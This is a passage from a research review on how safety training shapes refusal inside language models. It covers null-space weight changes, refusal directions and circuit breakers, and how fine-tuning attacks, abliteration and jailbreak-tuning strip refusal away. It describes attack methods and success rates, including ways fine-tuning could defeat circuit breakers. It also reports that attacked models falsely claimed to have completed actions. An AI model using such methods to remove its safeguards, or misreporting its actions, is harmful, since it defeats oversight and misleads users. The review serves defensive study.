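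The outputs a weight matrix can produce make up its column space, and the directions at right angles to that space make up the null space of its transpose. In all three versions, the outputs of ΔW lay largely in this null space of the original layer's matrix, so safety training had mostly added a signal that the layer could not previously produce.

Suppose a layer outputs three numbers, and the original weights can make only the first two nonzero. A harmful request that used to give (2, 4, 0) might now give (2, 4, 5), while a harmless one stays at (3, 1, 0). Jain and colleagues also found this kind of selectivity on the input side, where ΔW responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones.

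The null-space result is a little less striking than it sounds, because even a random weight change would have fallen mostly in the null space. These layers turned 192 numbers into 768, so the original matrix could reach at most a quarter of the output dimensions. A more informative comparison is with a model that received extra training on ordinary instructions, whose weight change lay noticeably less in the null space.

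The added signal separated the activations of safe and unsafe inputs into two clusters. For each input, Jain and colleagues measured

$$\tau(x) = \lVert a(x)-\mu_{\text{unsafe}}\rVert - \lVert a(x)-\mu_{\text{safe}}\rVert$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation and the two μ's are the cluster averages. A positive value means that the input sits closer to the safe cluster. The gap between the clusters grew in deeper layers, and it was wider after DPO or unlearning than after supervised tuning. In one DPO model, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variation among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe ones. This resembles the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in chat models.

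All three methods made the model refuse almost every plain unsafe input, but their resistance to adversarial inputs differed greatly. These results are for the higher of two learning rates. The last three columns give the model's accuracy at carrying out the task under attack.

| Method | Plain unsafe inputs refused | One safe and one unsafe task | Safe and unsafe text mixed | Task token absent from safety training |
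|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.8% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 99.6% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 99.9% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

DPO and unlearning held up much better against the weakest attack, but the other two attacks beat every method. Successful attacks produced activations close to those of safe inputs and barely triggered ΔW. The methods also seem to differ partly in degree. When Jain and colleagues scaled up the supervised model's ΔW, the model became more robust to jailbreaks and still handled safe inputs well.

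This is the best evidence that supervised tuning and DPO install the same kind of mechanism, but the study tested adversarial prompts, not fine-tuning attacks. A prompt avoids triggering ΔW and leaves it intact, whereas fine-tuning can change the weights themselves. In the three-number example, a fine-tuning attack could shrink the 5 back to 0 (restoration), or leave the 5 in place and train later layers not to respond to it (bypass). The study did not test which of these happens.

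Jain and colleagues tested real models less extensively. Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models also separated safe from unsafe requests, and in Llama-2 the weight change again lay largely in the null space. Meta had not released a version with only instruction tuning, so the researchers had to compare the chat models with base models. Their ΔW for Llama therefore reflects both instruction tuning and safety training, and they could not compare supervised tuning with DPO.

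### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

An earlier study of DPO looked at individual neurons. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium, a small base model, to avoid toxic language. (They are a different team from the one behind the 2026 patching experiments.) They relied on the fact that the output of an MLP is a sum over its neurons:

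$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here σ is the network's activation function, not the σ in the DPO loss. The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ responds to the residual stream, and the neuron then adds the value vector $v_i$ to the stream in proportion to that response. Some value vectors promoted insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of them from the last layer cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

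DPO cut the score to 0.208 but barely changed these vectors. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' key vectors, so those neurons fired less.

Lee and colleagues then reversed the effect by hand, making the key vectors of seven toxic neurons ten times larger. This brought the toxicity score back up to 0.458, almost exactly where it had started. But the edited model still differed internally from the original GPT-2, because it contained both DPO's offset and the seven enlarged key vectors. Its error on ordinary text also stayed at the level of the DPO model. A hand-made edit can therefore bring back the behaviour almost completely without restoring the model's original internal state, though ordinary fine-tuning might work differently.

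Lee and colleagues noticed that DPO's small, widespread changes looked unlike the localised wrappers in the 2023 study by Jain and colleagues. They conjectured that the KL penalty in RLHF-type objectives discourages large local changes, while ordinary fine-tuning permits them because it has no such penalty. The later grammar experiments complicate this idea, because supervised tuning and DPO produced the same kind of weight change there. But they don't refute it, since that analysis concentrated on the last two blocks and did not compare how widely each method spread its changes. GPT-2 was also learning to continue text politely, not to recognise and refuse dangerous requests.

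### Three larger models and three training methods

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) make the strongest case for different mechanisms. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: supervised tuning, supervised tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO. ORPO is a preference method that combines the supervised loss with a penalty based on the odds of the preferred and rejected answers. Unlike DPO, it has no reference model.

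Nguyen and colleagues trained both supervised versions on 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so they built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it. Some of the differences between ORPO and the other two may therefore come from the data.

They extracted a refusal direction from each model and measured the cosine similarity between directions at every layer. Each training method moved the direction away from the base model's and from those of the other methods. In all three model families, the directions from supervised tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented tuning. In Gemma, all three directions came closer together around layers 13 to 21, and the similarity between supervised tuning and ORPO then fell only from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen, only supervised tuning and ORPO converged in the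 middle layers, and in Llama the convergence was weakest.

A cosine of 0.72 means the two directions are about 44 degrees apart. They do differ, but they are much closer than two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions, which would be almost perpendicular. Some resemblance is expected because ORPO's loss includes the supervised loss. DPO's loss does not, so DPO's direction may not be as close to the supervised one.

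Nguyen and colleagues patched activations from harmless prompts into runs on harmful ones to find out which parts of the network cause refusal. Late layers had the most influence in every case, but the most influential components within those layers differed. In the table, a positive number means that a component supports refusal, and a negative number means that it works against refusal. The table also gives the share of 420 harmful test prompts, most of them jailbreaks, that drew a harmful answer.

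| Model | Training | Harmful answers | Components with the largest effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 34.3% | One attention head in layer 30 (−0.33) |
| | With reasoning | 6.7% | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) |
| | ORPO | 1.2% | Spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Supervised | 31.0% | Spread evenly (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| | With reasoning | 7.9% | MLPs in layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) |
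| | ORPO | 0.0% | Spread evenly (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised | 7.4% | MLPs in the top layers (positive) |
| | With reasoning | 4.3% | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) |
| | ORPO | 3.8% | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

The internal arrangement depends on both the training method and the model. Supervised tuning and ORPO produced much the same arrangement in Gemma but quite different ones in Llama. In Qwen, MLPs dominated regardless of the method.

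When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, Llama's attention head stayed among the top five components 98% of the time, but Gemma's rankings for supervised tuning and ORPO were unstable, as one would expect if many components contribute about equally. The reasoning versions of Gemma and Qwen write out their reasoning before they answer, so refusal may be determined while they write it rather than at the end of the prompt. This difference in timing could explain part of their distinctive pattern.

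The models were also vulnerable to different attacks. Role-play prompts got harmful answers from the supervised Llama 65% of the time, while its ORPO version blocked nearly all attacks. Qwen resisted role-play better but was more vulnerable to disguised spelling. Even after ORPO, removing the vowels from a harmful request worked on it 18% of the time. These figures are rough because each type of attack was tested with only 60 prompts, but they suggest that a model's internal arrangement may be related to which attacks work on it.

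Models that refuse through different circuits may still fail in the same way under a fine-tuning attack. The three models in each group started from the same base model, and an attack might return them to it even if it silences a few MLPs in one and retrains an attention head in another. If that happened, the models' activations should be more alike after the attack than before it, and closer to the base model's. If the activations stayed as far apart as before, or moved somewhere new, the training method would have affected how the models fail as well as how they refuse. Nguyen and colleagues did not fine-tune their models further, but they have released them, so others could run this test.

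A shared refusal circuit would not guarantee a shared failure either, because Leong and colleagues' two attacks damaged the same model in different ways.

### Pretraining also shapes the refusal circuit

The differences between Llama, Gemma and Qwen raise the possibility that refusal depends on circuitry that existed before safety training. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, tested this in two-layer transformers. The models learned two tasks, copying the first symbol of a string and copying the last. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout pretraining, while others began with 90% of one task and gradually moved to an even mix.

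The training order had a large effect on which components each task relied on. In models trained with the even mix, both tasks relied on second-layer attention, and disabling it cut accuracy to 52% on one task and 43% on the other. In models trained with the gradual change, disabling second-layer attention cut accuracy on copy-first to 2% but left copy-last at 99%, because copy-last relied mainly on the MLP.

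Bruijns and colleagues then trained each model to refuse one task and keep doing the other. In the evenly trained models, refusal used the shared attention route and spilled over onto the task they were supposed to keep doing. In the other models, refusal used both the attention and the MLP, with little spillover. The same safety training produced different refusal circuits because refusal used the components each model already relied on for the tasks.

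This result comes from toy models and involved no attack. The comparison also includes only 22 of the 100 evenly trained models, because the rest did not learn both tasks well enough. Still, the result suggests one reason Qwen might rely on MLPs under every method Nguyen and colleagues tried. It also means we would learn little about supervised tuning and DPO by comparing a supervised Llama with a DPO-trained Qwen, because the models' pretraining could account for any difference.

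### The evidence on RLHF

Jain and colleagues (2024) described RLHF but did not test it. Nguyen and colleagues left out PPO and similar methods because they generate new training data as they go, which would have spoiled the matched comparison. This gap matters because PPO trains on the model's own answers and DPO on a fixed set of pairs, so the two could reach similar behaviour through different internal changes. The KL formula they share does not rule this out, because it describes only ideal output probabilities.

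Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six preference methods, including PPO. They used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They then tested how well linear probes could distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones using each model's activations. PPO left the probes' performance about the same, and GRPO improved it. DPO and ORPO made it worse in Llama and Qwen. DPO appeared to rotate features that the model had before training, while ORPO appeared to weaken them. PPO and GRPO are both reinforcement learning methods, so their different effects are a reason not to treat RLHF as a single internal mechanism.

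These results provide little evidence about refusal. The training data covered general preferences for better answers, the starting models had already been instruction-tuned, and the probes did not test what caused the models' behaviour. The methods also changed the models by very different amounts. PPO lowered Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, only from 6.33 to 6.23 out of 10, so it may have preserved the model's internal features because it had little effect. ORPO cut the same score to 2.12, so the changes in the model's features may reflect damage to the model more than an effect of preference training in general. Sinha and colleagues did not attack any of the models.

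Many attacks target models trained with RLHF, but those models have also had other training. Meta trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, with supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF. Qi et al. and Leong et al. both broke its refusals, which showed that the combination was fragile but not which stage had failed or whether both had failed in the same way. The OLMo-3 checkpoints that Orgad et al. studied separate the stages, but each stage builds on the last, so an effect that appears after DPO may depend on the supervised fine-tuning before it.

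None of the studies discussed here trained supervised, DPO and PPO versions of a model from the same pre-safety checkpoint and then attacked all three. The argument that RLHF fails in the same way as the other two methods therefore rests mostly on the similarity of their objectives.

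## How the choice of attack changes the internal damage

A safety-trained model can break in different ways depending on how someone attacks it. If one study attacks a supervised model with harmful examples and another edits the weights of a DPO model, any internal difference between the models could come entirely from the attacks. Studies that hold the model fixed and vary the attack find large internal differences, although some of these may be due more to how hard the attack trained the model than to the type of attack.

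### Harmful examples and an obedient persona

Leong and colleagues ran an early test of this with their explicit and persona attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each attack used ten examples, and both attacked models scored about 4.5 for harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5.

They divided refusal into three stages. The model first recognises that a request is harmful and turns this into a refusal signal. It then opens its answer with a word such as "Sorry". Finally, it completes the refusal without producing harmful content.

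To study the first stage, they built linear probes from the safety-trained model's activations and applied them to the attacked models. In the safety-trained model, the probes clearly separated harmful from harmless requests from about layer 14 onwards. After the explicit attack, the probes still worked in the middle layers, but performance dropped sharply beyond layer 19. After the persona attack, they worked about as well as before at every layer.

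The explicit attack also moved the activations much further on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The persona attack moved both by about the same distance, and Leong and colleagues inferred that this shift was at right angles to the harmfulness direction. Equal distances don't prove this, because both sets of activations could have moved together along the harmfulness direction. But a large shift along that direction should have lowered one of their two probe scores, which depends on a cut-off.

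For the second stage, the researchers compared the raw scores, or logits, that the models gave to possible first words of an answer. Both attacks raised the scores of compliant openings such as "Here" by similar amounts, mainly through attention in the upper layers and the MLP in the last layer. The explicit attack lowered the scores of refusing words by 7.0 points on average, compared with 3.9 for the persona attack, partly through MLPs in layers 18 to 23. The harmfulness signal faded in the same region, so the two changes may be connected.

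In the third stage, Leong and colleagues began the answer with a refusal of up to 50 tokens and let the attacked model continue. Even the longest openings reduced unsafe answers by only about half. The persona model did worse than the explicit one, although its harmfulness signal was intact, and a system prompt encouraging safe behaviour helped only a little. Evidently, a model can still recognise harm and be hard to steer back to safety.

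### Three attacks on Qwen and Llama

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared a wider range of attacks on two newer chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In harmful supervised tuning, the models learned to imitate compliant answers to 64 harmful requests. In harmful reinforcement learning, they wrote their own answers to such requests, and a judge model gave higher scores to answers that violated a safety policy more seriously. The third attack, abliteration, edited the weights directly, without training, so that the model could no longer write along its refusal direction.

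All three attacks brought the models close to the maximum harmfulness score of 5 on two standard test sets. Kabir and Tiganj then asked the attacked models whether harmful requests violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse them, and how likely a helpful answer would be to contain usable harmful guidance. After reinforcement learning, both models gave much the same ratings as before the attack, even though they complied with those requests when asked directly. After supervised tuning, these judgements collapsed. Abliteration weakened them in Qwen but hardly changed them in Llama.

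In another test, they told the models to consider whether a request was unsafe before answering it. The table shows how this changed the harmfulness score, along with the models' accuracy on GSM8K (school maths problems) and IFEval (following instructions).

| Model | Attack | Harmfulness before and after reflection | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | – | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 5.00 → 1.00 | 83.7% | 66.8% |
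| | Abliteration | Moderate fall | 84.7% | 69.5% |
| | Supervised | 4.8 → 4.1 | 74.6% | 24.9% |
| Llama | None | – | 76.9% | 60.3% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 5.00 → 2.70 | 77.5% | 60.9% |
| | Abliteration | Larger fall than in Qwen | 77.0% | 60.9% |
| | Supervised | 4.9 → 2.5 | 2.4% | 23.6% |

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reflection works after reinforcement learning because the model still recognises harm, and has a negligible effect after supervised tuning because that recognition is gone. Their Qwen results fit this well, but in Llama reflection lowered the score almost equally after reinforcement learning (2.3 points) and supervised tuning (2.4 points). After supervised tuning, Llama had also lost almost all its maths ability, and its score on a coding test had fallen from 68.3% to zero, so some of its less harmful answers may have been muddled attempts to answer rather than refusals.

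The activations differed more consistently between attacks. By CKA, the models attacked with reinforcement learning stayed closest to the safety-trained originals and differed from them mainly in later layers. Supervised tuning caused the largest changes in both models and throughout the network.

Kabir and Tiganj also tried to repair the models by resetting the activation along the original refusal direction to its value in the safety-trained model. This restored much of the refusal after abliteration, some of it after reinforcement learning, and essentially none after supervised tuning. They describe abliteration as suppressing one feature and supervised tuning as causing broad drift. They describe reinforcement learning as leaving the safety representations in place but changing the behaviour they lead to, which looks like what this report calls a bypass.

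The repair results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Abliteration removes the refusal direction, so putting it back ought to help. The models attacked with reinforcement learning had kept much of their signal along that direction, so the repair had less to restore. The repair's failure after supervised tuning is more informative, but refusal may depend on several directions. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing one direction was enough to suppress refusal in smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. A failed repair using one direction therefore doesn't show that the model has lost all its refusal signals.

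Kabir and Tiganj also did not include a pre-safety checkpoint; their "base" models are the safety-trained chat models. The broad drift after supervised tuning could therefore have gone partly towards the pre-safety state or somewhere new. The drift after reinforcement learning was small, so it could have restored less of the pre-safety state, unless the pre-safety activations were already very similar to the chat models' by this measure.

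### A different route, or too much training?

Supervised tuning may have looked so different because it was much harsher. Kabir and Tiganj used a learning rate 100 times higher for it than for reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that this could explain part of the drift and loss of ability, and that stopping earlier would have left the supervised models less compliant. They trained each model only once per attack, so they could not tell how much the results vary between runs.

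The loss of ability also makes the models' judgements about harm harder to interpret. Both supervised models had become much worse at following instructions, so they might fail a questionnaire about harmful requests even if they had kept their representation of harm. Kabir and Tiganj partly guarded against this by reading the probabilities of the answer options, so that a badly formatted answer would not count against a model, but the model still had to understand the question.

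Both attacks produced near-maximum harmfulness scores, but they were less evenly matched on a larger pool of harmful prompts. Llama complied with 81% of these prompts after reinforcement learning but only 46% after supervised tuning, even though supervised tuning did more internal damage.

*Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares harmful supervised tuning at three learning rates with reinforcement learning on similar computing resources. The table gives the share of unsafe answers on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro.

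| Model | Attack | Unsafe answers | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 5.8% | 89.4% | 57.2% |
| | Supervised, low rate | 30.0% | 87.6% | 57.1% |
| | Supervised, middle rate | 65.5% | 33.2% | 49.6% |
| | Supervised, high rate | 68.1% | 49.4% | 45.8% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 78.6% | 89.2% | 57.1% |
| Ministral-8B | None | 20.1% | 73.0% | 42.6% |
| | Supervised, low rate | 69.0% | 74.2% | 38.6% |
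| | Supervised, middle rate | 64.9% | 70.4% | 35.8% |
| | Supervised, high rate | 70.9% | 43.2% | 38.0% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 75.0% | 41.4% |

Much of the damage comes from aggressive training. At the lowest learning rate, supervised tuning made Ministral comply with most harmful requests without hurting its maths, so the attack can work without broad damage. Kabir and Tiganj's supervised learning rate was twice the highest rate in this table. But no supervised run matched reinforcement learning, which produced more unsafe answers in both models and mostly preserved their abilities. *Bait* (2026) also describes several studies as agreeing that harmful reinforcement learning breaks safety more thoroughly than supervised tuning while preserving ability.

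One reason may be the way reinforcement learning generates its training signal. Both studies used GRPO, which samples several answers to each request and scores each one relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the group's average and standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four score 5, the differences from the average are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Supervised tuning, by contrast, keeps pushing the model towards the exact wording of its examples.

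Feng and colleagues also prove that the size of the reinforcement learning update is at most proportional to the square root of the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The update is therefore small when a model almost always gives the same answer. Reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model gives answers it could already produce, which may require smaller internal changes than learning to imitate someone else's text.

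This fits Kabir and Tiganj's finding that their models kept their abilities as reinforcement learning continued. They had turned off the KL penalty, so it can't explain why the models stayed close to their original state. The difference between the attacks is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A fairer test would compare activations after reinforcement learning with those after a supervised attack as mild as the low-rate run on Ministral. Feng and colleagues measured only behaviour, so they could not say whether Ministral had drifted broadly or simply bypassed its harmfulness signal.

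### Reinforcement learning also has side effects

Kabir and Tiganj's attacked models stopped refusing harmful requests. After reinforcement learning, they also claimed to have completed actions they could not perform and invented facts about things that don't exist. On one test of questions about non-existent entities, the share of false premises accepted rose from 16% to 97% in Llama and from 61% to 99% in Qwen. Supervised tuning had nearly the same effect, while abliteration raised the share to 76% in Qwen but lowered it to 13% in Llama.

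Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the models to accept almost any request, rather than removing a mechanism specific to safety. But refusal of harmful requests and refusal of impossible ones could still change separately. Fifty more training steps, with rewards for admitting when a request was impossible, cut false acceptance to 79% in Qwen and 2% in Llama, while both models remained about as willing to answer harmful requests as before.

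Attacks may not always preserve a model's harmfulness judgements either. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to remove a Gemma model's refusals. Its average harmfulness rating for 100 prompts fell from 7.97 to 5.96 on a scale of 0 to 9. The model still rated the prompts as fairly harmful, but its ratings changed more than Kabir and Tiganj's results would suggest.

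The subject of the training data seems to have mattered much less. When Kabir and Tiganj applied reinforcement learning to requests from a single category, such as deception or security risks, the models generally became harmful across all 16 categories tested. The models' activations were more similar to one another's than to those of the safety-trained original. The models may have converged on a common unsafe state, but they also started from the same model and were trained with the same judge and algorithm, which would make them similar anyway.

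### Harmless data and the last layers

Harmless fine-tuning does not train a model to give harmful answers, but it can still weaken refusal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuning on 100 everyday examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of harmful answers from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rate still reached 52.7% when the researchers selected the 100 examples whose training updates least resembled those from harmful data.

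To find out where the change happened, they gave Llama further safety training on 10,000 examples and then fine-tuned it on harmless data. They estimated how sensitive the model's refusals were to small changes in each block of weights, using the empirical Fisher matrix:

$$\hat F_b=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_b^{(i)}\big(g_b^{(i)}\big)^{\top}$$

For safety example $i$, $g_b^{(i)}$ is the gradient of the refusal's log-probability with respect to the weights in block $b$. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix built from these gradients, called sharpness, measures how sensitive refusals are to weight changes in the most sensitive direction. After harmless fine-tuning, sharpness for refusals rose 11.2-fold in part of the final layer's MLP. The equivalent rise in a comparison model trained to answer science questions was 1.2-fold.

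The study comes unusually close to a three-checkpoint test. The extra safety training had reduced sharpness about 100-fold across most of the network. Harmless fine-tuning raised it again in the final layers, but in most of the middle layers it remained far from its values before the extra training, so the model had not fully returned to its earlier state. This is only a partial test of restoration, because sharpness measures the effect of changing weights and does not describe the activations themselves, and because the starting model already refused most harmful requests.

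The activations suggest a bypass. When the researchers read intermediate activations as if they were the model's final output, the signal for refusing still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying in the safety-trained model's final-layer activation restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusing and complying, though a patch at the last layer is bound to restore refusal. The more useful finding is that copying earlier activations restored much less of the margin.

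After a harmful fine-tuning attack on the same Llama model, Lee and colleagues recovered much of the refusal by copying activations at about layer 15. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning may therefore damage the model at different depths. However, in their patching test, Lee and colleagues replaced activations at every generated token, while this study replaced only the one that determines the first token.

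Ability again fell along with refusal. Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, dropped from 68.6% to 55.0% after fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, a drop that is hard to describe as a narrow routing failure. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell less, from 74.3% to 69.7%, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

Fine-tuning Llama with LoRA on the same 100 examples hardly changed its rate of harmful answers or its MMLU score. With 5,000 examples, LoRA raised the rate of harmful answers to 44.8%, while MMLU fell only to 65.3%. Refusal can fail without a large loss of general knowledge. The amount of damage depends on both the training data and how freely training can change the weights.

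### Does safety lie dormant in reasoning models?

Training a model to reason at length can also make it less safe. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that reasoning hides the earlier safety mechanism but leaves it intact. They studied two models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, that had learned from long reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. In one test, the models gave harmful answers to 33% and 45% of requests.

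Adding examples of refusals to the prompt cut these rates to 17% and 23%, but also reduced the models' accuracy in maths. Li and colleagues then removed neurons that were important for reasoning but not for a set of safety examples, which made harmful answers much rarer. Removing 20% of neurons at random had little effect. Finally, they trained small LoRA adapters to make the full model's activations on harmful prompts resemble those of the pruned model. Harmful answers fell to 0% and 1%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by only one percentage point in each model. The same method cut harmful answers from 66% to 6% in a medical model and from 47% to 3% in a financial one.

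These results show that the models were easy to make safe, but they don't establish that an old mechanism had been dormant. Li and colleagues note that these DeepSeek models did not start from safety-aligned ones, so it is unclear what safety training the reasoning could have hidden. OpenThinker-7B is a cleaner case because it started from a safety-trained Qwen model. The repair cut its harmful answers from 43% to 0%, but Li and colleagues report the neuron-removal experiment only for the two DeepSeek models.

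The choice of neurons also favoured a safe result, because the procedure deliberately spared those that mattered for safety examples and the researchers chose how much to remove by checking safety on one of their test sets. The repair then trained the model on harmful prompts, with a target that included a reminder to avoid harmful content. This training could have taught the model some safety from scratch. A control model with no safety training would help settle whether it did.

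### Training away refusal or editing it out

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared two attacks on three chat models and three reasoning models. One was weight orthogonalisation, the same kind of edit as abliteration. The other was jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on mostly harmless data mixed with a few harmful examples that contain jailbreak instructions. Weight orthogonalisation reduced refusal more in three of the models, and jailbreak-tuning reduced it more in the other three.

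Jailbreak-tuning had much larger side effects than orthogonalisation. It raised the rate of factual errors in summaries by 41.2 percentage points on average, while orthogonalisation lowered it by 1.7 points. General performance fell by 13.4% after jailbreak-tuning and by 2.2% after orthogonalisation. In Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreak-tuning also cut the instruction-following score from 79.9% to 30.9%, while orthogonalisation left it almost unchanged.

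This doesn't mean training away refusal necessarily damages other abilities. In Halloran's attack, 98% of the training examples asked the model to continue passages from books, which could easily make it worse at following instructions. A run with only the book passages would have separated their effect from that of the harmful examples. Halloran also didn't measure activations, so the results can't show whether jailbreak-tuning left the harmfulness signal intact.

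The comparison shows that a single attack could mislead someone ranking models by safety. Judged by orthogonalisation alone, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B looks far more robust than the chat version: its refusal rate fell only from 81.2% to 70.6%, while the chat version's fell from 99.4% to 38.7%. But jailbreak-tuning reduced the rates to 34.8% for the reasoning version and 24.6% for the chat version, so both answered most harmful requests.

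## Circuit breakers and other training on internal representations

A model trained to refuse can still write a harmful answer if its refusal is switched off. Circuit breakers are meant to disrupt the harmful answer itself, so fine-tuning may have to defeat them in a different way. Some researchers have measured what circuit breakers do to activations, and others have fine-tuned the defended models and scored their answers, but none of the studies discussed here measured the activations after a successful fine-tuning attack.

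### How representation rerouting works

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) start from a finished chat model and keep a frozen copy for comparison. They then train the model on two sets of text. The harmful set contains harmful requests and answers that an uncensored model wrote. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

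When a model already refuses harmful requests, such a request puts it into a refusing state, and circuit-breaker training might then disrupt the refusal instead of the harmful answer. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zou and colleagues therefore included harmful answers without the requests and added refusals to the retain set. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on average with the bare answers and 5.8% without them. Leaving out the refusals made the model more robust but worse at conversation.

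At a chosen layer, let $h_{\text{pre}}$ be the frozen model's activation and $h_{\text{RR}}$ the activation of the model in training. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h_{\text{pre}}\cdot h_{\text{RR}}}{\lVert h_{\text{pre}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{RR}}\rVert}\right),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\lVert h_{\text{pre}}-h_{\text{RR}}\rVert_2$$

The rerouting loss applies to the harmful set and the retain loss to the retain set. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two activations, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training therefore pushes each harmful activation away from its old direction until it is at right angles to that direction. The retain loss penalises any change in the activations on harmless text.

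Suppose a harmful activation used to be (3, 4). Moving it to (4, −3) brings the rerouting loss to zero, and so does moving it to (40, −30). The loss specifies which direction to leave but not where to go or how long the new vector should be. (RMU, the unlearning method that inspired rerouting, instead pushes activations towards one fixed random direction.)

The balance between the losses shifts during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

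$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}}+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

With Llama's setting of α = 10, the rerouting weight falls from 10 to 5 while the retention weight rises from 0 to 5. Training first teaches the model to disrupt harmful text, then increasingly repairs any damage to its normal behaviour.

Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained a LoRA adapter on all linear layers from 0 to 20. They trained for 150 steps with 16 examples per step, which took about 20 minutes on one GPU.

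### What rerouting does to activations

To check that the training worked as intended, Zou and colleagues gave the trained Llama model the opening of an answer about making a drug and compared its activations with those of the original model. At layer 5, the two models barely differed. From layer 10 onwards, the cosine similarity between their activations changed sharply while the trained model was still reading the supplied opening. Its activations also often became much larger in norm, although the loss did not require this.

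The timing and size of the changes varied. When the researchers disguised the name of the drug, Mistral-7B-Instruct's activations changed only after the model had started writing. The cosine then fell slightly, while the length of the activations in later layers rose sharply. With an opening about making a bomb, the length rose at layer 20 but not much at layer 10. Measuring only cosine or only length could therefore miss part of what rerouting does.

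Rerouting also seems to work separately from refusal. In one test, Zou and colleagues pushed activations along a direction that suppresses refusal. The original Llama then gave harmful answers 91% of the time, compared with 9% for the rerouted version.

Zou and colleagues designed rerouting to withstand adversarial prompts, attacker-written openings to the model's answer, and manipulated activations. None of these attacks changes the model's weights, and they did not test rerouting against fine-tuning.

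### How fine-tuning could get past it

Fine-tuning could *cancel the rerouting*. If the adapter adds a matrix $BA$ to the original weights $W$, further training could learn a change close to $-BA$, at least for harmful inputs. The activations at layers 10 and 20 would then return to their original directions and lengths, which would count as restoration.

Fine-tuning could also *avoid the trigger*. The adapter has to respond to harmful text and ignore harmless text, so fine-tuning might change the early layers until harmful text no longer activates the adapter. The trigger does have gaps. When Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on a single narrow category of harm, such as cybercrime, the circuit breakers protected less well against other kinds.

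Fine-tuning could instead *build another path* to the harmful answer, using a new internal computation. The activations would stay far from their old directions, and the layers above 20, which have no adapter, would learn to turn the rerouted activations into fluent text.

Measurements could distinguish these possibilities. If the attacked model writes a coherent harmful answer while its activations at layers 10 and 20 are still at right angles to the original ones, it must be using another path. If the activations have returned to their original directions, copying in the layer-5 activations from the model before the attack could separate the other two explanations. A model that had only learned to avoid the trigger should start rerouting again, while one that had cancelled the rerouting should keep answering.

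The starting model also matters. The pre-safety model here is the chat model just before rerouting, and it may already refuse harmful requests. Before Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with only 12% of plain harmful requests, while Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 58%. An attack that restored the pre-safety Llama would therefore still leave a model that refuses most harmful requests. If a circuit-breaker version of Llama answers nearly all of them after fine-tuning, the attack must have broken ordinary refusal as well. In Mistral, cancelling the rerouting would be enough to restore compliance with more than half of plain harmful requests.

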